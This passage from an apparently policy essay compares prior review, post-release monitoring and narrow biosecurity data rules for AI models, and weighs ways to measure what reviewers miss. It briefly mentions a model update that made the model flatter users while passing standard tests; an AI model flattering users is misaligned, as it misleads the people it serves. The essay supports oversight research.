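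Mandatory review would address two of the causes, self-referral and weak powers, though much depends on whether the reviewers can block a release. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. A government can also abuse the power to block models, and Sexton admits that this or a future administration might do so for political reasons.

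The workload of review is a smaller obstacle for AI releases than for university research. Waeiss and colleagues warn that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a great deal of academics' time and can become a formality, but developers release far fewer frontier models than scientists write proposals.

Others would start review even earlier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing AI-enabled biology before research begins and throughout its life. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers 28 possible ways for governments to enforce an international halt to the most advanced AI research. These include reviewing research plans in advance and stationing full-time auditors in AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. But around half of the new techniques behind two leading models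 needed the computing power of fewer than eight high-end chips, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. Researchers could avoid review by not declaring such work, so advance review would again have the problem of relying on them to refer themselves.

A second group of writers puts more weight on what happens after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests of a model alone cannot reveal failures that arise when a customer builds it into a larger system, and that outsiders often know too little about how the developer made the model. This fits OpenAI's experience with an update that made its model flatter users, which passed the standard tests but annoyed users within days. Monitoring after release can also detect uses that no reviewer imagined, which giving reviewers a better remit or a stronger veto cannot do.

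*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes current monitoring practices as inconsistently applied and rarely standardised, with unresolved privacy problems. Monitoring works best for harms that begin small and happen often. A company can learn from the first hundred cases of fraud, but if someone used a model to start a pandemic, learning from the first case would come far too late.

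Bloomfield and colleagues offer a third reading, in which prior review covers only a few dangers that experts can define precisely. They sort data on pathogens into five levels. The lowest contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest contains data from which a model could learn how to make a potential pandemic virus more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity. Researchers would need approval to use this data, and would work with it inside a secure computer system that prevents them from copying it out.

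Some evidence suggests that restricting the most dangerous new data could make open-weight models safer. When developers left certain viral data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Retraining Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans then improved its predictions, which suggests that the data matter and that anyone who has them can undo the precaution. If such data were restricted, people who downloaded the models would lack what they needed to restore the missing ability. But some models need only genetic sequences to predict how well a virus will grow, and the restrictions would not cover data that already exist.

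The proposal is also designed to avoid the old failures. An independent board would write clear rules for all scientists, whoever funds them, with deadlines and a right of appeal. Scientists would still classify their own data first, but a committee would check every classification. Such precise rules would leave out everything nobody has defined, including most of the misuse that AI companies have reported so far. Lu and Lewis have a different worry, that focusing on dual-use risks distracts governments from promoting the benefits of biological AI. A narrow review would interfere with those benefits less than a broad one.

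The record best fits this third reading. Reviewers have done well when they knew what to look for and could test it, as with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and badly when they had to imagine what strangers might do. The pessimistic argument holds for fraud, propaganda and other common misuse of models that a company runs itself, and there developers should rely mainly on monitoring. It doesn't hold for catastrophes or open-weight models, because a developer has no good chance to intervene later. In those cases a weak review may still be the best protection a developer can offer, which is a reason to release such models more cautiously when the tests are inconclusive.

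### Finding out what reviewers miss

All three readings rely on guesses about sensitivity. Four remedies could replace some of the guesses with evidence.

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Following up papers and releases | Low for papers, higher for models | One large study of flagged papers |
| Reviewing a sample twice | About 10% more reviewing for a 10% sample | Two trials at NeurIPS, one of which included ethics flags |
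| Auditing a random sample of cleared cases | Depends on how thorough the audit is | No published results under the new US policy |
| Publishing refusals | Low, apart from disputes and secrecy | Mostly reviewers' opinions |

Following up is the most valuable of the four because it can reveal harms that no reviewer would have recognised. It doesn't have to take a large staff, since Nishi and colleagues did all their classification with a team of four. But they followed only flagged papers, and a study of the harms reviewers missed would have to include unflagged ones. For AI models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists three sources of information: how customers build a model into their products, how people use those products, and reports of incidents. With open-weight models, investigators would have little except incident reports. Borelli wants the government to make companies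 report incidents, which would also help here if the definition of an incident included misuse well short of a catastrophe.

Duplicate review has the best record as a measurement, but *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports drawbacks beyond the extra labour. The conference accepted 92 papers that it would otherwise have turned down, because one favourable committee was normally enough. Some authors also answered only the reviewers who seemed more likely to accept their paper. Two teams could similarly test the same AI model without seeing each other's results, but qualified testers are scarce, so this would be practical only for the most capable models. Frequent disagreement between the teams would show that one team is not enough, though agreement would not prove them right.

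Random audits work only if the auditors are better than the original reviewers. An audit of a quarter of the 1,000 invented releases, the largest share the new US policy allows for biology, would include about two of the nine misses. If the auditors, like the original reviewers, recognised only 13% of risky models, they would have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding any of the misses, and the review would look far better than it was. A small audit by specialists with plenty of time would be more informative than a large one that repeated the first check.

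Publishing refusals shows what reviewers caught but not what they missed, so it is the weakest of the four as a measurement. It can still help prevent a refused project from being accepted elsewhere. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study of security and privacy conferences, found broad support for the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but also found that a rejection alone mainly teaches the paper's own authors.

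Nishi and colleagues suggest a more discreet version, in which authors would have to tell the next conference they submit to, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the case again. Authors might leave out an embarrassing flag, though conferences that share a submission system could check. AI companies could likewise tell one another privately why they had withheld a model, since a competitor may be about to release one with the same ability.
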